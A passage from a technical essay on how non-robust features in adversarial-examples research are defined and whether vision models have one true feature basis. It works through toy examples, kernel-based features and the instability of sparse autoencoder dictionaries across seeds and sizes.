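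A containment mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Let x₁ have variance one and usefulness 0.8, let x₂ be pure noise with standard deviation 0.01, and let z = x₂/0.01 be the same noise scaled to variance one. The mixture 0.6x₁ + 0.8z has variance one (0.36 + 0.64) and usefulness 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Its weights on x₁ and x₂ are 0.6 and 80, so an attack with ε = 0.05 lowers its usefulness by about 0.05 × 80 = 4. Its robust usefulness is therefore about −3.5, although all of its predictive power comes from x₁, which the attack barely changes.

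| Feature | Usefulness | Robust usefulness at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| z (noise) | 0 | −5.00 |
| 0.6x₁ + 0.8z | 0.48 | −3.52 |
| 0.8x₁ − 0.6z | 0.64 | −2.36 |
| One of the hundred weak directions | 0.05 | −4.95 |
| The hundred directions pooled | 0.50 | −4.50 |

The pooled feature and the mixtures are much alike on these two numbers, although a classifier could replace either mixture with x₁ and lose nothing. Very little noise is also enough to change the label. A mixture with noise making up 2.5% of its variance still has a usefulness of 0.79, but its robust usefulness is about zero.

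Counting non-robust units can also give different totals for networks that behave identically. Suppose one network has a layer with two units that compute x₁ and z, and another has a layer whose units compute the two mixtures in the table, 0.6x₁ + 0.8z and 0.8x₁ − 0.6z. The second layer is an orthogonal transformation of the first, so a linear classifier on top of either can compute the same functions. For example, 0.6 times the first mixture plus 0.8 times the second gives x₁. Yet the first layer has one robust unit and one useless unit, while the second has two useful, non-robust units.

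This matters in practice because researchers often treat units as features. For example, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) defines features as the units of the layer before the output, and describes a feature as a property of the classifier.

### How the size of a change is measured

Whether a feature counts as non-robust also depends on how the size of a change is measured. In the artificial dataset from the start, feature A is a single number that usually equals the label, and feature B is the average of a hundred weak predictors. If the attacker can change every number by up to ε, B's usefulness reaches zero at ε = 0.2 and A's at ε = 0.8, so A is more robust. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, A's usefulness still reaches zero at 0.8, but B is now more robust because cancelling it means shifting a hundred numbers by 0.2 each, which is a change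 of length 0.2 × √100 = 2.

Each of the hundred numbers is also a feature, and its usefulness reaches zero at 0.2 under either limit. At a Euclidean limit of 1, all hundred are therefore non-robust, while their average is robust because an attacker can ruin any one of them but not all of them at once.

Distances conflict in other cases too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that, within a geometric model of data, robustness under one norm trades off against robustness under another.

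### Nakkiran's charge that the definition is vacuous

Nakkiran objects more generally that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the whole data distribution. If so, any distribution with a robust feature also has non-robust ones, and we can't learn anything about the distribution's structure from the fact that they exist.

Such a twin is easy to construct in his own task with black and white squares. Every pixel of a white image lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and every pixel of a black one between −1.1 and −0.9. Let the robust feature be the sign of the sum of the pixels. Its twin has the same value when all the pixels are within these ranges, and the opposite value otherwise. The two features are therefore equal on every image in the data, and both have a usefulness of 0.8 (one label in ten is wrong). An attacker who can change pixels by 0.11 can always push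 one of them out of range and flip the twin's sign. The twin's robust usefulness is then −1, while the original's is still 0.8.

No sensible training method would produce this twin, but Ilyas and colleagues' definition doesn't exclude it. A definition could exclude it by counting only functions that networks tend to learn as features, but "non-robust" would then partly describe networks. Nakkiran wants an "intrinsic" definition, which depends only on the geometry of the data distribution and not on a family of classifiers or a particular training sample. He says he knows of no satisfactory one.

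Restricting the functions too much causes the opposite error. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) constructs data that a linear classifier can label accurately but not robustly. The data also contain a robust feature, which depends non-linearly on a hidden subset of the inputs. Someone who considered only linear features would wrongly conclude that all the useful information in the data was non-robust.

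### What the permuted labels rule out

Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits mixtures like Goh's. But if all non-robust features were such mixtures, the permuted-label experiment would have failed, for the reason Engstrom and colleagues gave about containments. In the example above, an attack on 0.6x₁ + 0.8z uses almost its whole budget on the noise x₂, moving it by nearly 0.05, or five standard deviations, while x₁ still indicates the old label. A network trained on data relabelled this way would do no better than guessing on clean images.

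The experiment is probably evidence against twins as well, although Engstrom and colleagues don't discuss them in their reply to Nakkiran. If an attacker pushed white squares slightly out of range and labelled them "black", a new network would most likely learn to label white images "black" and so misclassify clean ones. It could in principle learn the twin instead, since the twin also fits the relabelled images. Excluding twins this way therefore relies on networks' tendency to learn some functions rather than others, which Nakkiran wanted to keep out of the definition.

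So the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition can express, namely that CIFAR-10 images contain class-predictive information that a small perturbation can overwrite. It doesn't show how that information divides into features. A network could reach 43.7% accuracy by learning one fragile pattern for each class or by pooling thousands of weak ones. Many of the non-robust features in an ordinary network could also be mixtures, as long as some are not. Ilyas et al. and Engstrom et al. both leave a more precise definition to future work.

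### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which they could describe vulnerability without listing features. The two classes are normally distributed, with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood and classifies a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The Mahalanobis distance is derived from the data and measures a change in standard deviations along each direction. A shift of 0.1 is negligible in a direction where the standard deviation is 10, but large in one where it is 0.01. The attacker's change is limited in Euclidean length, which treats all directions alike, so it can be small in Euclidean distance but large in Mahalanobis distance.

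To quantify the mismatch, they charge the attacker C times the squared length of the perturbation. (Their theorem leaves out the square, but the derivation needs it.) If the data have variances σ₁ to σ_d along their principal directions, the attack raises the loss by

Σᵢ ( Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1) )² − d

For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all the variances are equal, which makes the two distances proportional. In two dimensions with C = 10, variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of 0.47, while variances of 1.8 and 0.2 give 3.12.

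Rotating the coordinates leaves this number unchanged, so it avoids the problem with the rotated layer. But the formula doesn't contain μ, and it measures how badly an attacked point fits its class, not how often the classifier gets it wrong. A direction like x₂, with little variance and no difference between the classes, raises the total even though the classifier gives it no weight. Ilyas and colleagues say that the mismatch corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features, but this measure also counts directions that are useless for classification.

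Robust training in the model leaves the estimated means unchanged and blends the two distances. Where the true variance is s, the robust learner uses

s/2 + 1/λ + √( s/λ + s²/4 )

The number λ falls as the attack gets stronger. With no attack 1/λ is zero and the result is s. With 1/λ = 0.1, variances of 1.8 and 0.2 become about 2.00 and 0.37. For the same difference between class means, the standard classifier weights the low-variance direction nine times as heavily as the other, and the robust one only about 5.3 times. It relies less on that direction even if the direction is useful. (The proof is for a slightly relaxed attack, which approaches the real one as the number of dimensions grows.)

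In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) separate three things in a linear model: how the data vary, which directions the attacker can easily change, and which directions training defends. They find that some directions can be defended without reducing accuracy on clean data. When the attack is concentrated on directions that are on average unrelated to the label, strong enough adversarial training removes all the additional errors the attack causes. When the attack is aligned with the direction that determines the label, more defence means more errors on clean data, so the best strength of training is a compromise between clean accuracy and robustness.

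This suggests a way to tell Goh's two constructions apart. A classifier trained to ignore x₂ loses no accuracy, because x₂ never helped, but one trained to ignore the pooled directions does. Defining non-robust features by this loss would exclude mixtures, though the definition would still depend on the attacker's distance measure and on what other features the classifier could use instead.

### Features from a kernel

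In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) use the theory of very wide networks to define features. In the limit of infinite width and tiny training steps, a network becomes a kernel machine, which classifies an image by its similarity to each training image. The similarity measure, called the neural tangent kernel Θ, compares how the network's outputs on two images would respond to the same small changes in the weights. It depends on the architecture but not on the data.

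Let Θ(X, X) be the table of similarities between all pairs of training images, with eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ, and let Y be the list of training labels. The trained network's output is then a sum of terms, one for each eigenvector:

fᵢ(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ · Θ(x, X)ᵀ vᵢ vᵢᵀ Y

Tsilivis and Kempe treat each term as a feature. They measure a feature's usefulness by how accurately its sign classifies new images, and its robustness by the same accuracy after a one-step attack on that feature alone.

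For cars and planes from CIFAR-10, the features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust. Some made sense to people. The fourth seemed to capture an image's dominant colour, and the fifth its horizontal edges. The top features also looked fairly similar across seven kernels. But many of the first hundred were useful and non-robust, and these looked random to people. Since networks in this regime learn the features with large eigenvalues first, they would learn robust features early in training and non-robust ones later.

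Goh had found no clearly useful, non-robust features among the principal directions of trucks and frogs. The classes and attacks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that the answer depends on which functions count as features.

Tsilivis and Kempe also define robustness differently from Ilyas and colleagues. They count a feature as robust if an attacker can't drive its accuracy to nearly zero. In the artificial dataset, an attacker who can change each number by 0.9 reduces feature A's correlation with the label from 0.8 to −0.1, so A is non-robust by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. But A's sign never flips and its accuracy stays at 90%, so A is robust by Tsilivis and Kempe's definition.

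Tsilivis and Kempe tried to build a robust classifier by keeping only the robust terms of the sum, but in general they couldn't get worthwhile accuracy without losing robustness. Part of the reason may be their lenient test, which only requires a feature to keep some accuracy under attack. This doesn't guarantee that a sum of such features is robust. If every feature instead stayed positively correlated with the label under attack, the sum would too, because one perturbation aimed at the sum can't do more damage than separate perturbations aimed at each feature.

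Adversarial training also changes a network's features, as well as selecting among them. In an ordinary convolutional network, the kernel changes during training. Tsilivis and Kempe found that on CIFAR-10 it changed faster at first under adversarial training than under standard training, then stabilised earlier. The top features changed, and the twenty largest eigenvalues came to dominate the kernel more. The robust network therefore had partly different features, so a list of the standard network's robust features would not describe it.

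The kernel makes the choice of features less arbitrary, but the features still depend on the architecture and the training sample, so they aren't a property of the data alone. When two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors is equally valid. The method best approximates networks that are very wide and trained in small steps. It works well for these networks, whose accuracy eventually fell to zero under attacks computed from the kernel without access to the trained weights.

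### Other definitions

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to correlation with the label. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) discusses calling a feature non-robust if a perturbation can make its distribution nearly the same for both classes. Suppose a feature is always 0 for one class and either −2 or 2, with equal probability, for the other. Both classes have mean zero, so the feature is uncorrelated with the label and not even useful to Ilyas and colleagues. Yet it identifies the class perfectly, and no change of 0.5 can hide the difference. (Its square, scaled appropriately, would count as useful and robust by their definition too.)

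*Robust Feature Inference* (2023) treats features as directions in a network's penultimate layer and gives each one a separate robustness score for each class, so the same feature can be robust for cats but not for trucks. Its practical aim is to approximate the classifier using only the most robust features. It also notes that splitting a classifier into a robust part plus a non-robust part is difficult in general when the output is non-linear.

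Theorists often avoid the problem by building the distinction into artificial data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) assigns each class one robust and one non-robust vector and places them in different patches of the image. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses a few strong robust features and many weak non-robust ones, and calls this an approximation. Such data are good for testing how training affects features of a known kind, but they can't show that the features in photographs divide the same way. Mouton and colleagues still used a definition based on correlation in 2026.

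An earlier paper, *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (Garg, Sharan and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to a definition that doesn't depend on a choice of units. Its method uses only a dataset and a measure of distance, without labels or a network. It connects every pair of images closer than some threshold, then assigns each image a number so that connected images get similar numbers while the numbers as a whole still vary. The best assignment is an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes the connections. If the images form two well-separated clusters, each cluster gets its own value, and no small perturbation can move an image from one cluster to the other.

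Garg and colleagues proved that if any robust function of the dataset exists, their method finds one whose robustness they can bound. The bound is informative only when the connections between data points have enough structure, which often requires an extremely large dataset. In a test on all 45 pairs of handwritten digits, a related bound correlated at 0.52 with how well adversarially trained networks did under attack, after they removed one outlier. The method ignores labels, so its features aren't guaranteed to be useful.

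To get k features instead of one, they take k eigenvectors. They prove that perturbing the images changes the features little, but only after allowing for an invertible linear map, which can rotate, stretch and mix them. This is harmless for a linear classifier, which can adjust its weights to compensate. But the guarantee covers the set of k features as a whole, not any single feature.

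## Whether vision models have one true set of features

Garg and colleagues' guarantee of robustness applies only to a set of features as a whole. Many interpretability researchers hope for a true feature basis, which would identify individual features and let researchers label each one as robust or non-robust.

### Four separate claims

This hope combines four claims, which can be true or false separately:

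1. Existence: for each image, a few features from a fixed list add up to the network's activations.
2. Uniqueness: only one list does this, apart from the order and scale of its entries.
3. Use: the network's later layers compute with these features, so changing one changes the output in a predictable way.
4. Legibility: people can understand what each feature responds to.

If activations did not have to be sums of only a few features, a feature basis would always exist, because any activation can be written as a sum over individual neurons. Uniqueness alone is also easy to achieve, since the principal directions of the activations are unique as long as no two have the same variance. But hardly anyone expects a network to compute with those directions. A direction may also look meaningful to people without affecting the output.

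None of the three camps in the dispute over adversarial examples states its view in these terms, but their arguments imply roughly the following:

| Position | Existence | Uniqueness | Use | Legibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations change non-robust features | Assumed | Not needed, since the definition allows mixtures | Standard models use non-robust features as well as robust ones | Not for everything a standard model uses |
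| Perturbations exploit bugs and artefacts | Not needed | Not needed | Networks also respond to quirks that predict nothing | Possible for an artefact once someone knows what produces it |
| Perturbations exploit interference | Yes, as overlapping directions | Usually assumed | Yes, with errors caused by the overlaps | Yes, once someone separates the overlapping directions |

The sharpest disagreement is about whether people can understand the features a model uses. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a standard model can be both faithful and meaningful to people. A faithful explanation has to include the non-robust features, because the model relies on them, and those features mean nothing to people. They say researchers have to change how they train the model to get explanations that are both faithful and meaningful.

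The argument depends on how large the units of explanation are. If Gorton and Lewis are right, a perturbation slightly increases the activation of many largely unrelated features, each of which might make sense on its own. An explanation that listed them all would be faithful, but perhaps too long to be very useful. People can also understand patterns they cannot see, as biologists understand the ultraviolet markings on flowers. The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't rule out either possibility.

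### Recognisable features in robust models

Robust models are the best evidence that networks can have features that people can interpret. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) compared standard and robust ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and Restricted ImageNet. Using the same matching procedure as Ilyas and colleagues, they adjusted one photograph until it produced activations close to those of another.

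With a standard network, the adjusted picture often still looked like the first photograph, even though its activations nearly matched those of the second. With a robust network, it came to resemble the second photograph, even when the starting image was random noise or when the second photograph showed a kind of object that was not in the training set. When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of the change, they could still closely match the second photograph's activations in the standard network. In the robust network, they could do so only with changes much larger than those it was trained to withstand.

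They also adjusted images to raise the activation of a single unit. In the robust network, this produced recognisable patterns, such as stripes or red limbs, and a given unit produced the same pattern from different starting images. The standard network's units mostly produced patterns that meant nothing to people.

These results support the claim that the features are legible, but they provide little evidence about whether the features are unique. Two images with the same activations in a layer still have the same activations after any rotation of that layer, so matching activations can't single out particular directions as the true features. The single-unit pictures do concern particular directions, but in the networks that Szegedy and colleagues studied in 2013, random directions looked as meaningful as single neurons. Showing that a robust network's units are special would require the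 same comparison in that network.

Engstrom and colleagues describe robust training as imposing a "human prior". The trainer chooses a set of changes that people ignore and trains the network to keep its output stable under them. As expected, the network's features then look more familiar to people. A different set of changes would favour different features, so the familiar look does not by itself show that robust training reveals true features that noise had hidden in the standard model.

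The features people can interpret may therefore belong to a robust network rather than a standard one. A list of the robust network's features would not explain well how a standard network fails, because a small attack changes the standard network's answer while barely changing those features.

The human prior doesn't explain everything. Training only required the network's answers to be stable under small changes to an image, yet the recognisable images appeared after much larger changes and for unfamiliar objects. The robust network seems to have learned something fairly general about what images look like. This doesn't show whether a standard network contains the same features underneath its fragile ones.

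### Whether adversarial training purifies existing features

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) argue in *Feature Purification* that vision models do have one true set of features. In their account, adversarial training mostly keeps the features that standard training has learned and removes a small, fragile part from each.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove this for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data. Each input is x = Mz + ξ, where the columns of M are the true features, the entries of z measure how strongly each feature is present, and ξ is noise. Only a few entries of z are non-zero, and the label is the sign of a weighted sum of them. Standard training gives each neuron a large weight on true features, but gradient descent also keeps adding a small amount of anything that correlates with the label on average. Over time, these additions give every neuron a small component that combines all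 the features, which they call a dense mixture.

A simplified example shows why this makes the network fragile. Suppose there are 10,000 features at right angles to one another, and the label is the sign of the sum of their values. Each neuron has a weight of 1 on its own feature, plus an extra weight of 0.003 on every feature. A clean image contains 25 features, each with the value 1 or −1. Their sum typically has a magnitude of about 5, so these extra weights change a neuron's input by only about 0.003 × 5 = 0.015.

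An attacker now adds 0.01 to every feature. This change has a length of 1, a fifth of the image's length. Without the mixture, a neuron would receive an extra 0.01, which a threshold could easily filter out. With the mixture, every neuron receives another 0.3 (0.003 × 10,000 × 0.01). Yet the cosine similarity between each neuron's weights and its own true feature is still about 0.96.

The dense mixture doesn't fit neatly into any one explanation of non-robust features. In the example, it measures the sum of all the features, so it predicts the label perfectly on clean images, but a small change can reverse it. That makes it a useful, non-robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues. It is also an artefact of gradient descent, and a network can lose it without losing accuracy because the pure features already determine the label. The true features are at right angles, so interference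 between overlapping features isn't the cause. Overfitting isn't the cause either, because the proof holds even with unlimited training data.

Allen-Zhu and Li also looked for purification in an AlexNet and a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. For most neurons, they expect the cosine similarity between the weights before and after adversarial training to be high (say, at least 0.8), and the similarity to the random starting weights to be low (say, at most 0.2). They report that real networks behave this way.

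This evidence is weaker than it looks because adversarial training started from the standard network's weights, so some of the similarity could mean only that the weights did not move far. Purification apparently lowered accuracy on clean photographs too. The standard ResNet-34 networks had over 80% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while the robust ones had over 65% and over 42%.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that adversarial training can bring a network closer to the true features when the data have them. They built their data from a fixed list of features, so the theorem can't show that photographs have such a list.

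### Dictionaries that change with the random seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a more direct test of uniqueness, because researchers can train two on the same activations and compare their features. Much of this work concerns language models. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

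In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared 42% of their features. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features, and SAEs trained for longer shared a larger one. Features found by only one SAE were often easy to interpret, so they are hard to dismiss as noise. One, for example, responded to abbreviations in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose therefore regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up activations, not as a list of what the model truly uses.

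The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, on GPT-2 Small, another language model. They then added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information.

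The larger dictionaries had the opposite problem. When Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions that a first one had learned, many split into simpler parts. A feature for "Einstein", for example, split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that making SAEs larger is unlikely to produce one correct dictionary, and suggest choosing the size to suit the task.

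Vision models show the same instability. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained several kinds of dictionary on DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images. They repeated the training four times, changing only the seed, and measured stability as the average cosine similarity between matched features. Their own method, the relaxed archetypal SAE, forces every feature to stay close to a weighted average of real activations. The table also includes two versions of non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that adds up parts without subtracting any:

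| Dictionary method | Variation in activations explained | Stability between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE (a fixed number of active features) | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE (a learned threshold) | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

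Fel and colleagues say that a stability of about 0.5 means, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear when the seed changes. The average could also be about 0.5 if every feature reappeared in a much altered form. Either way, two dictionaries can reconstruct the activations equally well and still differ greatly. The SAE with a sparsity penalty was more stable than the TopK SAE, as Paulo and Belrose had found in language models.

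The archetypal SAE is stable and reconstructs the activations well, but its stability doesn't prove that it has found the network's true features. Different runs may agree because the method's constraints leave them little room to differ. Fel and colleagues' sample code starts every run from the same list of cluster centres, so unless they recomputed the centres for each run, some of the agreement came from that shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about a widely used collection of SAEs for language models, all of which started from the same random seed.

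The three stable methods also produce dictionaries whose features have much in common. Stable rank is the total squared length of a dictionary's features divided by the part that lies along the dictionary's strongest direction. It is between 5 and 7 for the stable methods and between 87 and 142 for the others. In the archetypal dictionary, about a sixth of the total lies along a single direction, compared with less than 1% for the TopK SAE. Such overlapping features will look fairly similar even when they are wrongly matched, which probably raises the stability score.

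Researchers were still debating these questions in 2026. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) tries to define an indivisible feature. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) refers to hidden redundancy and mixed meanings in its subtitle, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether SAEs do better than random baselines. According to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, which fits the DINOv2 results.

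### Agreement between models

Another argument for true features is that different networks seem to converge. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even between models of images and models of text. They suggest that the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of the world. They measure similarity by checking whether the inputs that one network places close together are also close together in the other.

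Even perfect agreement on this measure would not pick out a set of features. Suppose one network represents objects by two numbers, "red" and "round". A red brick is (1, 0), a blue ball is (0, 1) and a tomato is (1, 1). A second network has the same representation rotated by 45°:

| Object | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Red brick | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Blue ball | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
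| Tomato | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

All distances and angles between the objects are the same in both networks, but the second network has no unit for "red" or for "round". More generally, if the rows of a matrix A are a network's activations on a set of images, many similarity measures use only the table of dot products AAᵀ. Rotating the activations by Q gives

(AQ)(AQ)ᵀ = AQQᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ

so these measures cannot detect the rotation. Gupta and colleagues' proof about transfer used the same freedom to build two networks that compute the same function with different directions.

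*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for shared features directly. It uses a single list of coefficients Z for several vision models and gives each model its own decoder to turn them back into activations. If the method works well, the models share information that a single sparse description can capture. This is better evidence of common features than a similarity score, but it doesn't show that only one set of features would work. If ZD reconstructs the first model's activations using a dictionary D, and the second model's activations are the same except for a rotation Q, then Z(DQ) reconstructs the second model's activations equally well. Any other dictionary that works for the first model can be rotated in the same way, so the models could share many dictionaries.

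Similarity measures can also miss features that networks share. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) addresses this problem, as its title indicates. Two networks can represent the same features but pack them in different ways into fewer dimensions than there are features, as the toy classifiers of Stevinson and colleagues did when their inputs were independent. The overlaps between features then differ, and so do the distances between images.

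Convergence is also weak evidence about non-robust features. Dot products mostly reflect the directions along which activations vary most, so two networks could get a high similarity score and still differ in faint patterns. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between supervised and self-supervised encoders, which suggests that networks trained on different objectives may share coarse features but differ in fragile ones.

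### When a set of features is unique

To single out one set of directions, researchers have to assume more about the features than that they reconstruct the activations. Identifiability theorems specify which assumptions are enough. If the features are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, no amount of data can identify their directions, because rotating the features gives exactly the same distribution. Fel and colleagues cite more general results by Locatello and colleagues that an autoencoder is not guaranteed to recover the underlying concepts unless its built-in assumptions match the process that produced the data.

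SAEs assume that features are sparse, and this assumption can distinguish between the two networks in the example. Suppose a proportion p of objects are both red and round, like the tomato, and the rest are only one of the two. The directions "red" and "round" then need 1 + p non-zero numbers per object on average, and the rotated directions need 2 − p. Sparsity therefore favours "red" and "round" if p is below a half and the rotated directions if p is above a half, even though redness and roundness are the same in both cases.

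Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that sparsity can guarantee a unique dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries. The proof assumes that each data point is an exact combination of at most k dictionary entries, that no two such combinations give the same point, and that there is enough data to cover the possible combinations. Even then, the dictionary is unique only among those of the same size. Real SAEs don't meet these conditions. The ones in the table leave at least a tenth of the variation unexplained, and nobody knows the right size in advance. In Leask and colleagues' coloured-shapes example, the six-entry dictionary and the nine-entry one both reconstruct every shape.

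SAEs trained with different seeds can disagree even if there is a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima where training can stop. There might be one best dictionary that training rarely finds, or many equally good ones, and a researcher who has only the trained SAEs can't tell which.

Fel and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by using images whose contents they knew. They made twelve sets of collages, each image combining four objects from a list of 9 to 20, and passed them through a vision model. They then trained dictionaries on the activations, with exactly one entry per object, and checked how accurately the best single entry for each object indicated whether it was present. For DINOv2, the TopK SAE averaged 81% and the relaxed archetypal SAE 94%.

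The baseline for these figures is high. If the four objects in a collage are all different, always answering "absent" is right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20. The TopK SAE's score is therefore less impressive than it sounds, but the archetypal SAE clearly recovered a good deal. However, it was given the number of objects, which is unknown for photographs. The test also assumes that the network treats each object as one unit, but it might use parts, colours or textures instead.

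### Whether features are directions at all

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, examined DINOv2 with a much larger archetypal dictionary and questioned whether directions are the right kind of unit. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and represents each as a list of 768 numbers, called a token. The dictionary had 32,000 entries, used eight per token on average, and explained over 88% of the variation in the activations.

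Fel and colleagues found that many of the dictionary's entries pointed in similar directions, while some pairs, such as "white shirt" and "black shirt", pointed in almost exactly opposite ones. Information about a patch's position was dense. Under the simplest theory of superposition, entries would be nearly perpendicular and only a few would be active at once. Entries that were often active together were only slightly more likely to point in similar directions (a correlation of 0.28), and even this may result from how such dictionaries reconstruct activations.

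Some of the crowding probably comes from the method. In the earlier stability experiments on DINOv2, the archetypal constraint raised the largest overlap between dictionary entries from 0.73 to 0.97. But Fel and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on a dictionary. Within a single image, the tokens form a smooth, low-dimensional shape that follows the outlines of objects, even after information about position is removed.

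They therefore propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which a token is a sum of several mixtures, each a blend of a few typical examples, or archetypes. One mixture might place the token near "rabbit" among the animals, another near "brown" among the colours and a third near "fluffy" among the textures. Attention in a transformer works in a similar way. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights, and the network adds the heads' outputs together.

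If this is right, a concept is a region near an archetype, and we shouldn't be looking for a list of directions. Pushing a token along the "rabbit" direction would first make it more like a rabbit, then move it outside the range of activations that real images produce. But treating concepts as regions doesn't by itself make the set of features unique. If we add a vector to every animal archetype and subtract it from every colour archetype, all the possible sums stay the same, so the activations alone can't determine where the archetypes are.

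The same study found that different tasks rely on different dictionary entries. Fel and colleagues trained linear classifiers on DINOv2's activations and calculated how much each entry contributed. The classifiers often recognised an object using entries that were active everywhere in the image except on the object. They found the outlines of objects using entries that responded to borders.

These contributions don't show that DINOv2 computes with the dictionary entries. If the activations are A = ZD and a classifier multiplies them by W, its output is ZDW, so any dictionary that reconstructs A divides the output among its own entries. Another dictionary would divide it differently, and both sets of contributions would add up to the same output. The researchers also added the classifiers, which aren't part of DINOv2.

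*Archetypal SAE* comes closer to testing whether networks use the features in a dictionary. It compares the dictionary's entries with the directions that networks trained on labels use to score each class. With 32,000 entries, the average similarity between a class direction and its closest entry was 0.31 for a TopK SAE on a ResNet-50 and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. For a vision transformer, the figures were 0.29 and 0.50. But a higher score is not necessarily better. If a network scored "cat" by adding four perpendicular features of equal weight, such as ears and whiskers, a dictionary with exactly those four features would get a similarity of only 0.5.

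### Testing non-robust features inside a dictionary

The strongest evidence that a model uses particular features would come from changing those features and observing the effect. The sparse autoencoder experiments on robust and standard classifiers by Gorton and Lewis and by Bereska and colleagues give some evidence about how adversarial training changes a network's features. But reconstruction errors and counts of active features don't show which features cause a wrong answer.

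To test whether a standard image classifier relies on non-robust features, a researcher could train an SAE on it and measure each coefficient's usefulness and robust usefulness, as Ilyas and colleagues define them. The researcher could then hold the useful but fragile coefficients at their average values and measure accuracy on clean and attacked images. Attacks should become less effective whether these coefficients represent non-robust features or only bugs or interference. Clean accuracy should also fall if the network relies on non-robust features and the dictionary has isolated them, but it should change little if the coefficients reflect only bugs or interference. As a control, the researcher would do the same to equally active coefficients that are not fragile.

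The part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, about a tenth of the variation in the DINOv2 experiments, would complicate the test because it could easily contain faint patterns. Discarding it might weaken attacks for reasons unrelated to the removed coefficients, while keeping it might leave non-robust features in place after the intervention. A small perturbation could also change the encoder's coefficients much more than it changes the network's behaviour.

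The researcher would also have to design new attacks for the modified network, since old ones might fail only because they were designed for the original. The test would need several dictionaries, because the features an SAE learns depend on the seed. If removing fragile coefficients had the same effect in each dictionary, the network would probably contain the fragile information in some form, even if the dictionaries divided it into different features.
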